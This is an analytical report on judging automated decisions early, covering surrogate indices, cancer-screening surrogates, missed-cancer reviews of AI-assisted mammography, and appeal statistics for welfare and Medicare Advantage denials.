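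The failure would eventually show among borrowers who were on time at month three. Without review, 4% of them default. With review, 4.8% do, because the 95 borrowers in every hundred who count as on time include two who default at a rate of 40%, while the other 93 default at 4%. Prentice's condition requires the default rate among on-time borrowers to be the same with and without review. The lender can't see the gap until the loans have had time to default, and would need about 12,000 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Checking the assumption therefore takes as long as judging the review by defaults directly, and needs about two-thirds as many loans.

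The prediction fails because the old rates of 40% and 4% describe different kinds of borrowers. People with steady jobs tend to make their first payments on time and to repay in full, so much of the gap may be due to the job rather than the early payment. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden common causes like this one lead an index to overestimate long-term effects. The early measure can also improve while the final outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. This could happen if borrowers made the early payment by taking out a more expensive loan elsewhere. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) attempts to deal with hidden causes.

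Online companies know this problem well. One participant in the workshop said that people active on day 7 of an experiment tend to be active on day 60, but that a team could raise its day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Athey and colleagues discuss clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. They suggest using several early measures together, such as clicks and time spent on the website, because a trick that improves one is less likely to improve them all. The lender could add payments in months four to six, but it would have to wait longer for the results.

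Comparability can also fail, though sometimes with less damage. Suppose unemployment rises, and 50% of late borrowers and 8% of the others now default. If review works as it did in the original example, the true default rates are 10.9% without it and 10.1% with it. Both forecasts were far too low, but the difference of 0.8 points is close to the 0.7 predicted from the index. A bank that relied on these forecasts would set aside too little money for losses, but it could still use them to judge whether review helps.

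The index also exaggerates the effect of whatever it is used to evaluate if people who did well early in the old data went on to receive extra help. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that the benefits of the later help are then attributed to the early measure. A lender would create this problem if it had offered payment holidays only to customers with a good early record.

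### Tests against known long-term results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme because its long-term results were already known. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside, California, randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to recover that result from only the first few quarters, using 13,725 people in three other parts of California as the old data.

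| Quarters of early data | Effect so far on employment (points) | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Assuming after six quarters that the early effect would last would have given a badly wrong estimate, because the programme moved people into work quickly and the control group later caught up somewhat. The index came within 0.3 points of the actual effect. That is impressive, but we know only in hindsight that six quarters were enough. After one quarter, the index's estimate was 1.1 points, which was wrong despite a standard error of only 0.3.

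The full data also allowed a check of the assumptions. With one quarter of early data, Prentice's condition clearly failed. With six quarters, the early measures captured almost all of the programme's effect. Comparability failed even then, since people in Riverside ended up working slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record, but the gap was only about one point. The six-quarter estimate depended almost entirely on assuming Prentice's condition. Without that assumption, the data would have been consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

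Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes worked. Its standard errors were about half those from the real outcomes. They found no sign that the index was less biased where it predicted outcomes better in the old data. A lender's model can therefore predict defaults well and still get the effect of review wrong.

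In the largest test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate index based on 14 days of Netflix data to predict results at 63 days (*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*). The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, about four in five of the changes had no significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would also have matched most of the conclusions. The index's performance on beneficial changes is more informative. It identified 65% of the changes that proved beneficial. Of the changes it rated beneficial, 79% were beneficial and none were significantly harmful.

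Zhang and colleagues argue that getting results faster justifies missing a third of the good changes. Netflix could make up the loss by running 53% more experiments, and two-week tests would allow up to four times as many. This reasoning suits a company that can try thousands of small changes and reverse the bad ones, but a county considering one bail algorithm can't make up for a wrong answer by testing more algorithms.

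The job-training and Netflix tests were also easier than tests of most automated decisions would be, because their long-term outcome was an average over the whole period, including the early data. The first 14 days make up 22% of a 63-day average. A default in month 20 or a death in year eight doesn't overlap with the early measurement in this way.

Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals, in which a change helps at first and harms later, or vice versa, are rare on online platforms but cluster in changes to content quality. Facebook once removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Removing the filters would have looked beneficial on an index built on early activity.

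### Late-stage cancer as a substitute for death

In cancer screening, the leading candidate for a substitute outcome is the number of cancers diagnosed at a late stage. Rebolj and colleagues collected 57 randomised trials that compared screening with less or no screening and reported both late-stage cancers and deaths. Across all cancers, the correlation between screening's effects on the two outcomes was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.79 for breast cancer, 0.91 for lung cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer. On average, screening reduced late-stage cancers by 13% and deaths from the disease by 12%.

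The clearest exception was a trial of liver cancer screening in Qidong, China. Late-stage cancers fell by 46%, but deaths did not fall. Even patients diagnosed early had a very poor outlook, so early detection did almost nothing to help them.

The choice between counting late-stage cancers and calculating them as a share of all cancers matters a great deal. The share's correlation with deaths was only 0.30. Screening that finds many harmless early cancers lowers the late-stage share even if it prevents no late-stage cancers. Extra detections raised sensitivity in MASAI in a similar way. In the Malmö mammography trial, the late-stage share fell by 33%, while the rate of late-stage cancers fell by 17% and deaths by 4%. Rebolj and colleagues advise against using the share.

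Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy, who all worked on that review, argued less than a year later that its main method could not settle the question. They simulated trials in which late-stage cancer was a perfect substitute and trials in which it was a useless one, because screening reduced late-stage cancer without preventing any deaths. The average correlation was 0.61 for the perfect substitute and 0.41 for the useless one. For breast cancer alone, the figures were 0.58 and 0.32. The real trials' correlation of 0.79 is higher than any of these averages, which is mildly encouraging, but with only a dozen trials the correlation can easily be some way from the average.

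A useless substitute outcome can correlate with deaths by chance. If one group happens to include fewer people with aggressive tumours, it will have fewer late-stage cancers and fewer deaths, whatever screening does. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten trials, with 20,000 people in each group, in which screening cut late-stage cancer by 12.5% but prevented no deaths. A standard analysis still found a significant link between late-stage cancer and deaths in 86% of the sets.

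Only 14 of the 57 real trials reported late-stage cancers after screening had ended but before the main results on deaths. The other 43 show at best that late-stage cancers and deaths moved together, but an evaluator needs to know whether the early outcome would have predicted the later one.

### ScreenTrustMRI's "early detection failure"

The ScreenTrustMRI researchers published their main results at the end of November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that they used a composite outcome called early detection failure, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, there were 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with supplemental MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. The trial had 1,315 women, so if the groups were about equal in size, roughly three women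 with supplemental MRI and 17 without it had such a cancer. The difference is about three times what chance would typically produce.

This composite is a better substitute for death than the number of cancers that MRI detects because, like the interval cancer rate, it gains little from overdiagnosis. It also counts cases rather than a share of all cancers, which avoids the problem in the Malmö figures. But it counts a 16-millimetre tumour with a good outlook the same as a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Nobody knows yet how many deaths, if any, are prevented by avoiding the 14 or so failures.

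The trial is also a better test of MRI than of the algorithm. Software selected the women in both groups, so the comparison shows that MRI helps those women, but not that the software selects better than another method would. The researchers point to DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. Interval cancers fell by 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE and by 19.4 per 1,000 in ScreenTrustMRI. This suggests the software found women with more to gain from MRI, but comparing separate trials of different women gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

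### What would justify relying on a substitute

Sasieni and colleagues still regard late-stage cancer as a reasonable candidate for a substitute outcome, because stage strongly predicts survival and screening is supposed to work by finding cancers earlier. They propose testing each step in this reasoning, mostly with data that don't require another mortality trial.

Two of their checks use cancer registries and can be done before the trial. The first is whether patients with late-stage cancer die much more often than patients with early-stage cancer. They suggest a difference of at least 30 percentage points within five years. The second is whether at least half of the deaths come from cancers that were diagnosed late. Researchers should also find out whether the cancers that the test detects are deadlier than other cancers at the same stage, because a blood test that reacts only to aggressive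 tumours might find them early and still save few people. If there is a difference, researchers should replace stage alone with a prediction of deaths that accounts for it. Once a pilot programme is running, they should compare survival among people with different screening histories and check that patients with screen-detected cancers get prompt and proper treatment.

Sasieni and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, but the checks are useful outside medicine. In the loan example without review, late payers account for 2.8 of the 6.5 percentage points of default, or 43%. Even a review that prevented all early lateness would leave more than half of the defaults, so a lender tracking early lateness would often be watching the wrong borrowers.

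No set of checks fully replaces long-term results. The workshop participants agreed that a platform must run at least some long experiments to validate an index, and that an index generally works only for the kind of change it was tested on. For example, an index from experiments on notifications may fail for experiments on ranking. The participants also noticed that the evidence is biased, because companies stop obviously harmful changes early and so learn little about how the substitute behaves when a change does harm. A lender could reduce both problems by following a random sample of reviewed and unreviewed loans to the end of their term and starting a new sample whenever the review procedure changes.

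Partial results can help before that follow-up is complete. Liu, Levis and colleagues propose a method that starts with an estimate based on the real outcome and adds a substitute only where that appears to reduce the total error. If the substitute is poor, the method relies on the real outcome. The method can make a long trial more precise, but it needs real outcomes for some of the people in the study, so it can't give an answer in the first month.

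The evidence an evaluator needs also depends on the decision to be made. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* separates the evidence for stopping a trial early from the evidence that screening works. Stopping a trial because late-stage cancer has not fallen could miss a real benefit, since screening can save lives in other ways, for instance by finding early tumours even earlier. Sasieni and colleagues would accept a clear benefit on a well-supported substitute, along with favourable estimates of costs and harms, as grounds for a pilot programme. They would still require the trial to keep following its participants, so that the health service could end the pilot if the data on deaths contradicted the earlier result.

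## Reviewing missed cancers to see whether the AI or the readers erred

A third way to judge a decision is to re-examine the evidence behind it. This method is most developed in breast screening, because clinics keep the original mammograms and a later diagnosis shows where in the breast to look. The radiologists who judge a mammogram at screening are called readers. If a cancer is later diagnosed, a separate panel of radiologists examines the mammogram again to try to establish whether the readers could have seen the cancer and, if AI also analysed the image, whether the AI marked it.

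The panel can't start until a cancer has appeared, so this method is no quicker than counting interval cancers. But unlike a count, it can distinguish mistakes from cancers that nobody could have found at screening.

### From the registry back to the mammogram

England's official guidance for clinics, *Breast screening*, sets out the procedure. A registry or hospital reports that a woman with a clear screen now has breast cancer, and the screening service retrieves her old images. The review then has three steps:

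1. At least two panel members examine the old images separately, without seeing those taken at diagnosis. They record any abnormality and how suspicious it looks.
2. They look at the diagnostic images to check whether the abnormality was at the site of the cancer.
3. They put the case in a category.

Most researchers sort cancers into some version of three categories. A cancer was missed if the earlier image shows an obvious abnormality at its site. It showed minimal signs if the image shows a subtle abnormality there that a competent reader might reasonably have let pass. Otherwise it was not visible. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, estimate that panels class 20–25% of interval cancers as missed.

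Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers from Bergen, Norway, in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*. The women had been screened by tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices. Three radiologists classed eight of the cancers (17%) as missed and 19 (41%) as not visible. They classed the other 19 as showing minimal signs. In ten of these (22% of all the cancers), the signs were significant and some readers might have recalled the woman. In the other nine (20%), the signs were too vague to justify a recall.

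### Hindsight

A reviewer who knows that a tumour later appeared in the upper left breast will search that part of the old image and, because of hindsight bias, may see a warning in a faint shadow that meant little at the time. Readers at screening have no such clue, and in England they find cancer in only about nine of every 1,000 women.

The panel in an informed review knows about the diagnosis and has the later images, while a blinded panel doesn't know which women went on to have cancer. Houssami and Hunter describe a strict version of blinded review in which organisers slip the old images into the readers' routine work. More often, organisers mix the old images with normal mammograms for a special session.

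The share of cancers classed as missed depends heavily on how the review is designed. In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists reviewed the same 231 interval cancers in four ways. The share classed as missed was 20% when they worked blinded and alone, 23% in blinded pairs, 34% when an informed group agreed on a verdict, and 36% when they were informed and worked alone. It fell to 1.3%, or three cancers, under a stricter rule that counted a cancer as missed only if several radiologists had rated the image at least "probably malignant".

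Panels class more cancers as missed when they know that every woman had cancer. McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, describes a study in which panels classed 12–15% of 59 interval cancers as missed when the films were mixed with 416 others, and 25–27% when they saw only interval cancers. Radiologists from the clinics that had read the films were no less likely than outside radiologists to class a cancer as missed.

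Mixing in normal mammograms also shows how many healthy women a panel would have recalled to catch the cancers. In Stockholm, the panels wrongly picked out 3–11% of the normal films. The figure was much higher when Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, had five outside radiologists review mammograms from an earlier trial in Bergen. At least two of the five noted something in 43 of 90 mammograms (48%) from women who remained free of cancer. At least two also noted something at the cancer site in 39 of 91 mammograms (43%) from women whose cancer was found at the next screen, but given the rate in healthy women, this is weak evidence of widespread error. The threshold was low, since even a finding rated "probably benign" counted. In a later informed review, the same radiologists classed 17 of the 91 (19%) as missed.

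Subelack and colleagues also used a blinded review, mixing 90 normal mammograms among the Swiss interval cancers. The panel judged 37 of the 119 cancers (31%) potentially missed, which is rather high for a blinded review. One possible reason is that the panel had no diagnostic images and couldn't check whether the abnormality it saw was the cancer. Some of the 37 mammograms may have shown a harmless abnormality in one place while the cancer was invisible in another.

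A blinded review is the fairer test of whether the readers fell below a normal standard, because it is closer to the conditions in which they worked. An informed review is better for learning what early cancers look like. The 2005 study recommends both. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* points out that even a careful verdict of "missed" is not a finding of negligence, because the panel judges visibility only in retrospect.

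### Sharing out the errors

To work out who erred, an evaluator needs to know whether each cancer was visible, whether the AI marked the right place, and whether the readers recalled the woman.

| Was the cancer visible? | Did the AI mark the right place? | Readers recalled the woman | Readers did not recall her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both right | Correct AI mark dismissed by readers |
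| Yes | No | AI miss | Shared miss |
| No | Yes | – | AI mark that the panel cannot confirm |
| No | No | – | Nothing to see |

Two cells contain dashes because readers seldom recall a woman for a cancer that shows no sign. Nearly all interval cancers belong in the right-hand column. AI misses, meaning cancers that the readers found without a correct AI mark, appear only among cancers detected at screening. A panel that reviews only interval cancers will therefore find the readers' errors but none of the AI errors that readers corrected.

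*How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) examined both kinds of cancer in Rogaland, Norway. The AI gave low scores to 26 of the 949 cancers that readers found at screening. A panel reviewed 24 of these and judged five suspicious enough to count as clear errors by the AI.

Counting only interval cancers also omits many of the readers' own errors. In the earlier Bergen trial, the informed panel found 18 missed cancers, of which 17 were detected at the next screen and only one was an interval cancer. The 17 still count as misses, though missing such cancers may do less harm because they probably grow more slowly than interval cancers.

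It can also be hard to say whether the readers "recalled the woman", because a consensus meeting may discuss the mammogram after the two readings, and further tests may wrongly clear a woman whom the readers recalled. Of the 37 potentially missed cancers in Switzerland, 23 had gone to a consensus meeting at the original screening. Doctors had done further tests, including some biopsies, on 15 of the women without finding the cancer. In those 15 cases the readers had acted on a suspicion, and the failure came later or concerned a different spot. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, found a similar pattern in Norway. The odds of a missed interval cancer were three times as high if one reader had found the earlier mammogram suspicious, and about six times as high if both had.

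The table below uses the published totals to sort the 46 cancers from the later Bergen study. A cancer counts as visible if the panel classed it as missed or as showing significant signs.

| | AI marked the right place | AI marked only a wrong place | AI made no mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Not visible, or signs too vague | 6 | 7 | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 19 | 46 |

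The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cancers (35%), but the panel thought a reader might have acted on only ten of those (22% of the 46). If only the cancers classed as missed count as visible, the ten fall to five (11%). Of the other 30 cancers, eight were misses shared by the AI and the readers, and in 22 there was little or nothing to see. The panel did not see the AI's marks during the review, so the marks can't have influenced its judgment of what was visible.

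### A high score on the wrong spot

Suppose the AI gives a mammogram a high score because of harmless calcium specks in the right breast, and the woman later develops a cancer in the left. An evaluator who looks only at the score will credit the AI with detecting the cancer. But a reader who followed the AI's mark would have examined the specks, found them harmless and probably cleared the woman. Moshina and colleagues add that further tests might have uncovered the cancer by accident. That would not be evidence that the AI had detected it.

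In Bergen, 27 of the 46 mammograms had an intermediate or high score, but on 11 of those 27 (41%) the AI had marked the wrong spot. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), a study of 148 US cases, found that the AI flagged 90% of the mammograms on which readers had missed a cancer but correctly located only 35–68% of the visible cancers, depending on the type.

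A study led by Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital gave the AI credit only when it marked the exact site of the cancer. The software located 73 of 224 interval cancers (32.6%), according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*.

Evaluators should hold readers to the same standard as the AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared one product with 1,258 readers from the British screening programme. When a correct answer required identifying the right spot and not just the right breast, the AI's sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5%, and the readers' fell from 87.5% to 83.2%.

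Even a mark in the right place can be weak evidence that the AI detected the cancer. Radiologists image each breast from two directions, and a real abnormality often shows in both views. Koch and colleagues found that the AI marked the right place in both views for 79% of the cancers detected at screening, but for only 22% of the interval cancers with the top score. Some of the single-view marks may have landed on the site of a future cancer by chance.

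### Marks that no reader saw

In most of these studies, researchers ran the AI on old mammograms years after the readers had cleared them. The readers in Bergen never saw the AI's ten correct marks on visible cancers, so those marks don't belong in the cell for marks that readers dismissed. Nobody knows how many the readers would have accepted.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, give the best-known estimate of how far such marks could reduce interval cancers. They ran an AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancer, and it gave 143 of them the top score of 10. In 83 of those 143 cases, the cancer showed at least minimal signs and the AI had marked it correctly. Lång and colleagues therefore put the potential reduction in interval cancers at 19% (83 of 429).

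The 19% reduction is an upper limit. About one mammogram in ten gets the top score, while the Swedish programme recalls about 3% of women, so readers would have to dismiss most top-scored images. If the AI could flag only 4% of mammograms, the potential reduction would fall to 11%, and at 1% it would be under 5%. Lång and colleagues also warn that readers may ignore a correct mark and that further tests may fail to confirm a cancer. The second problem occurred among the Swiss women whom doctors tested and cleared. Readers who know the AI's score might also recall more women, which would catch more cancers but cause more false alarms. MASAI's result, from a later version of the same software, is compatible with both no reduction and the full 19%.

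Readers have good reason to dismiss most of the AI's marks. In Bahl's study, the AI wrongly flagged about 14% of the mammograms that readers had correctly cleared. At that rate, if readers cleared 1,000 women and two later had an interval cancer, the AI would on average locate fewer than one of the two cancers and flag about 140 healthy women.

*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both placed in their top 5% for cancer risk, although the women had no cancer in the following six years. In about 70% of cases the AI had marked calcium specks. Two radiologists rated 93% of the mammograms as normal when they could compare them with the woman's earlier images, and 58% when they could not. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, so hindsight probably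 made the marks look more harmless than they would have at screening.

The nearest thing to evidence about marks that readers really dismissed comes from Johns Hopkins University, where radiologists had the AI's output during routine work. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 screening mammograms for at least a year. Their figures fill four cells:

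| | Readers recalled the woman | Readers did not recall her |
|---|---|---|
| **AI marked the cancer** | 172 | 3 |
| **AI did not mark the cancer** | 15 | 15 |

The readers found 15 cancers that the AI had not marked, and failed to recall only three women whose cancers it had marked. Among the other 15 interval cancers, the AI gave a low score to eight and marked the wrong place in seven. These results don't prove that the readers were better than the AI, because its marks may have led them to many of the 172 cancers, and nobody recorded what the readers thought before they saw its output.

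The readers may not have been wrong to dismiss the three marks either, because no panel judged whether the cancers were visible. Among women with no previous breast surgery or biopsy markers, only 2.2% of mammograms with an intermediate or high score contained a cancer, so readers must dismiss nearly all the marks on such mammograms. Nine of the 18 interval cancers were found only because high-risk women had an additional MRI scan, and some of those may not have been visible on a mammogram.

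The MASAI researchers are now reviewing the interval cancers from their trial. Radiologists in the AI group saw the AI's marks as they worked, so if they did not recall a visible cancer that the AI had marked, they dismissed the mark. The panel can also compare the two groups. If the marks help readers notice visible cancers, the AI group should have missed fewer of them. However, only a large effect would be clear, because the numbers are small. If 39% of the trial's interval cancers are visible, as in the study by Lång and colleagues, the AI group would have about 32 and the control group about 37. Two counts of that size typically differ by about eight through chance alone.

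### Why the shares differ

| Study | Interval cancers | What the panel found | AI marked the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshina and colleagues | 46 | 17% missed, 22% significant signs | 16 (35%) |
| Subelack and colleagues | 119 | 31% potentially missed | Not checked |
| RSNA | 224 | Not reported | 73 (33%) |
| Ambinder and colleagues | 18 | No panel review | 3 (17%) |
| Lång and colleagues | 429 | 13% missed, 26% minimal signs | 83 (19%), visible cancers with the top score only |
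| Koch and colleagues | 120, all with the top score | 11% missed, 11% significant signs | 93 (78%) |

Much of the variation in the last column comes from what the researchers counted. Koch and colleagues included only cancers that the AI had given its top score. Their 93 correct marks are 30% of all 305 interval cancers in their area, close to the figures from Bergen and Massachusetts. So AI run retrospectively seems to mark the site of about a third of interval cancers, although the products and score thresholds differed.

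The share that readers might have acted on is smaller and depends on which signs count. In the Rogaland study, the AI had correctly marked 25 cancers that were missed or showed significant signs (8% of all interval cancers). If vague signs also count, as they do for Lång and colleagues, the total is 56 (18%). The panel could see the AI's marks while judging, which may have made it more willing to say that signs were visible.

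The low figure from Johns Hopkins has two likely causes. Readers there had the AI's help, so they were more likely to find a cancer at screening if the AI had marked it correctly, and the remaining interval cancers were mostly ones it had not marked. Chance may also have played a part, because 3 out of 18 is compatible with a true share from about 6% to 39%.

The panels' verdicts differ partly because some panels were blinded and others informed, and partly because the programmes screen at different intervals. A cancer that appears soon after a clear mammogram is more likely to have been visible on it. Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, studied one English centre. Their figures imply that about 24% of the invasive interval cancers in the first year were visible in retrospect, compared with 8%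 in the third.

AI could in theory make the panels' verdicts more consistent. Lång and colleagues suggest using it to classify interval cancers, since it analyses the old image without access to the diagnosis. That might help a panel judge the readers, but it would be circular if the panel were also judging the same AI.

### What patients are told

In England, the category a review panel gives an interval cancer decides what the screening service must do. About 6,000 women a year there develop an interval cancer, according to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*. The guidance calls a case "satisfactory" if the panel finds no reason to recall the woman, "satisfactory with learning points" if the cancer is visible with hindsight but hard to see, and "unsatisfactory" if the cancer is obvious and every panel member would have recalled her. It estimates that about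 80% of interval cancers were not visible, 13% showed signs too subtle for most readers to detect, and most readers would have detected the remaining 7%. That 7% would be about 420 women a year.

An unsatisfactory case counts as a safety incident and triggers the duty of candour, a legal duty to be open with patients when care goes wrong. *RSNA16* (2016), a conference report, describes a talk in which the radiologist Eleanor Cornford argued that clinics must define clear misses consistently, and that telling a woman about a miss as soon as possible is not always best for her.

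*Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* tries to let the patient choose whether to learn the result of the review. The service writes to ask her, without revealing the result in the letter. She can decline and change her mind later. If she accepts, she can receive the result in writing or meet a specialist nurse and a clinician who did not read her mammogram. Women in the other categories can also ask for their results, but the service has no duty to write to them first.

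The threshold for rating a case unsatisfactory is high. If panel members disagree, or think the cancer is obvious only with hindsight, they must choose "satisfactory with learning points". Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues report just one unsatisfactory case among about 225 invasive interval cancers, compared with the 16 or so expected from the national estimate of 7%. The centre may have had unusually good readers. Requiring everyone to agree probably explains some of the gap too, since the national estimate counts cancers that most readers would have detected. The panel may also hesitate to choose a rating with legal consequences for colleagues, although the Stockholm study found no such leniency.

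The English categories do not depend on what an AI marked. If software correctly marks a subtle cancer and the readers dismiss the mark, the case is still classed as "satisfactory with learning points" as long as one panel member would not have recalled the woman. The service would have no duty to contact her about the review, and she would learn of the dismissed mark only if she asked for the result and the clinic chose to mention it.

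## Appeals, complaints and court reversals as evidence of error

A panel that rereads mammograms starts with a diagnosis from a registry. No comparable event follows when an agency refuses a benefit, an insurer declines to pay for treatment or a platform removes a post. But the person affected may know that the decision was wrong, and can ask for a review. If a tribunal then finds that a refused claimant qualified all along, it has exposed a wrongly harsh decision, a kind of error that registries seldom reveal.

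Appeals data are incomplete in much the same way as selectively labeled data, because evaluators see a second verdict mostly for people who received the strict decision and then had the knowledge, time and health to fight it.

### From refusal to court

In Australia, a person who disputes a welfare decision must first ask the agency to review it, and can then go to a tribunal and finally to a court. The times in this table come from the *Social Security Issues Paper* by the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how Australians challenge government decisions.

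| Stage | Who decides | Typical time | What the evidence loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | An officer who did not make the original decision | The agency aims to finish 70% within 49 days | People who never ask, and all the results, because the agency doesn't publish them |
| First tribunal review | A tribunal member, usually without the department taking part | Median of 14 weeks | People who give up after internal review |
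| Second tribunal review | The tribunal again, with the department taking part | Median of 21 weeks | Cases that the two sides settle |
| Federal Court | A judge, on questions of law | Can take years | Disputes about the facts |

The agency processed about 3.7 million claims in 2023–24. In the same year the tribunal received 4,741 requests for a first review of payment decisions and 858 for a second. Inquiries had heard that some people got conflicting information about their rights or too little explanation of the decision, and that the agency steered others from a formal review to an informal one. The tribunal's figures do not include anyone who gave up for these reasons.

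Appeal counts also omit mistakes that officials correct informally, such as when a claimant phones and the official fixes the error the same day. An agency that corrects its obvious mistakes early will send mostly hard cases to the tribunal and may lose fewer of them than an agency that defends every decision, even if the second agency's first decisions were no worse.

### Between 8% and 98%

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal and the tribunal reverses 80 of the refusals. Assume for now that the tribunal is always right. Then 80 of the refusals were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody knows how many of the other 900 were wrong. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were right, to 98%, if all 900 were wrong.

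Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and w the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. Then

share wrongly refused = ar + (1 − a)w

In the example this is 8% + 0.9w. The appeal statistics include a and r but not w, and w matters most when few people appeal.

An evaluator could assume that people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Then w is at most 80%, and the range narrows to 8–80%. The assumption is plausible but not safe, because illness or a lack of advice can stop people with good cases from appealing.

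Differences in appeal rates can also help show how many unappealed refusals were wrong. Suppose similar claimants deal with different offices more or less by chance, and some offices explain the right to appeal better than others. If the success rate is still high where more people appeal, many of the unappealed refusals elsewhere are probably wrong too. If it is much lower there, the additional appeals are weaker cases.

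The most direct remedy is to draw a random sample of the unappealed refusals and have independent reviewers decide them from scratch. Suppose they review 100 of the 900 and find 30 wrong. The estimate for all refusals becomes 8% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 43%. These 100 extra reviews, as many as the tribunal has already done, narrow the range from 90 percentage points to about 16. The reviewers need the power to request missing documents, as a tribunal can, or they will uphold refusals that an appeal would have overturned.

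### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare, most of them over 65. For many services, the insurer must agree in advance that the treatment is necessary, a step called prior authorisation. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, wholly or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, wholly or in part.

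The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined one service more closely in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The table shows the formula's results for both sets of figures and for KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

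| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

Appeals succeeded almost three times as often in Medicare Advantage as in traditional Medicare, yet the two ranges overlap almost entirely.

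In 2022 the inspector general published a review of 250 Medicare Advantage prior authorisation denials, drawn at random from those that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019, but people appealed only 7.5% of denials, so about 6% of all denials were overturned on appeal. If each of those reversals corrected a real error, only about 8% of the unappealed denials were wrong. Applying the 80% overturn rate to all denials would therefore have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

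The 13% may not hold today, and it is an average over all services, so the share of wrongful denials could be much higher for nursing facilities. Reversal rates do vary by service. MedCity News (2026) reports that insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with the 95% for nursing facilities. Even at 13%, insurers would have wrongly denied more than 500,000 requests in 2024.

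More recent figures are less useful. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals succeeded in 2025. That figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so it isn't evidence of a fall from 80.7%. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so there is no way to calculate even the wide range for 2025.

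### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The contractor naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's review. It denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they decided themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

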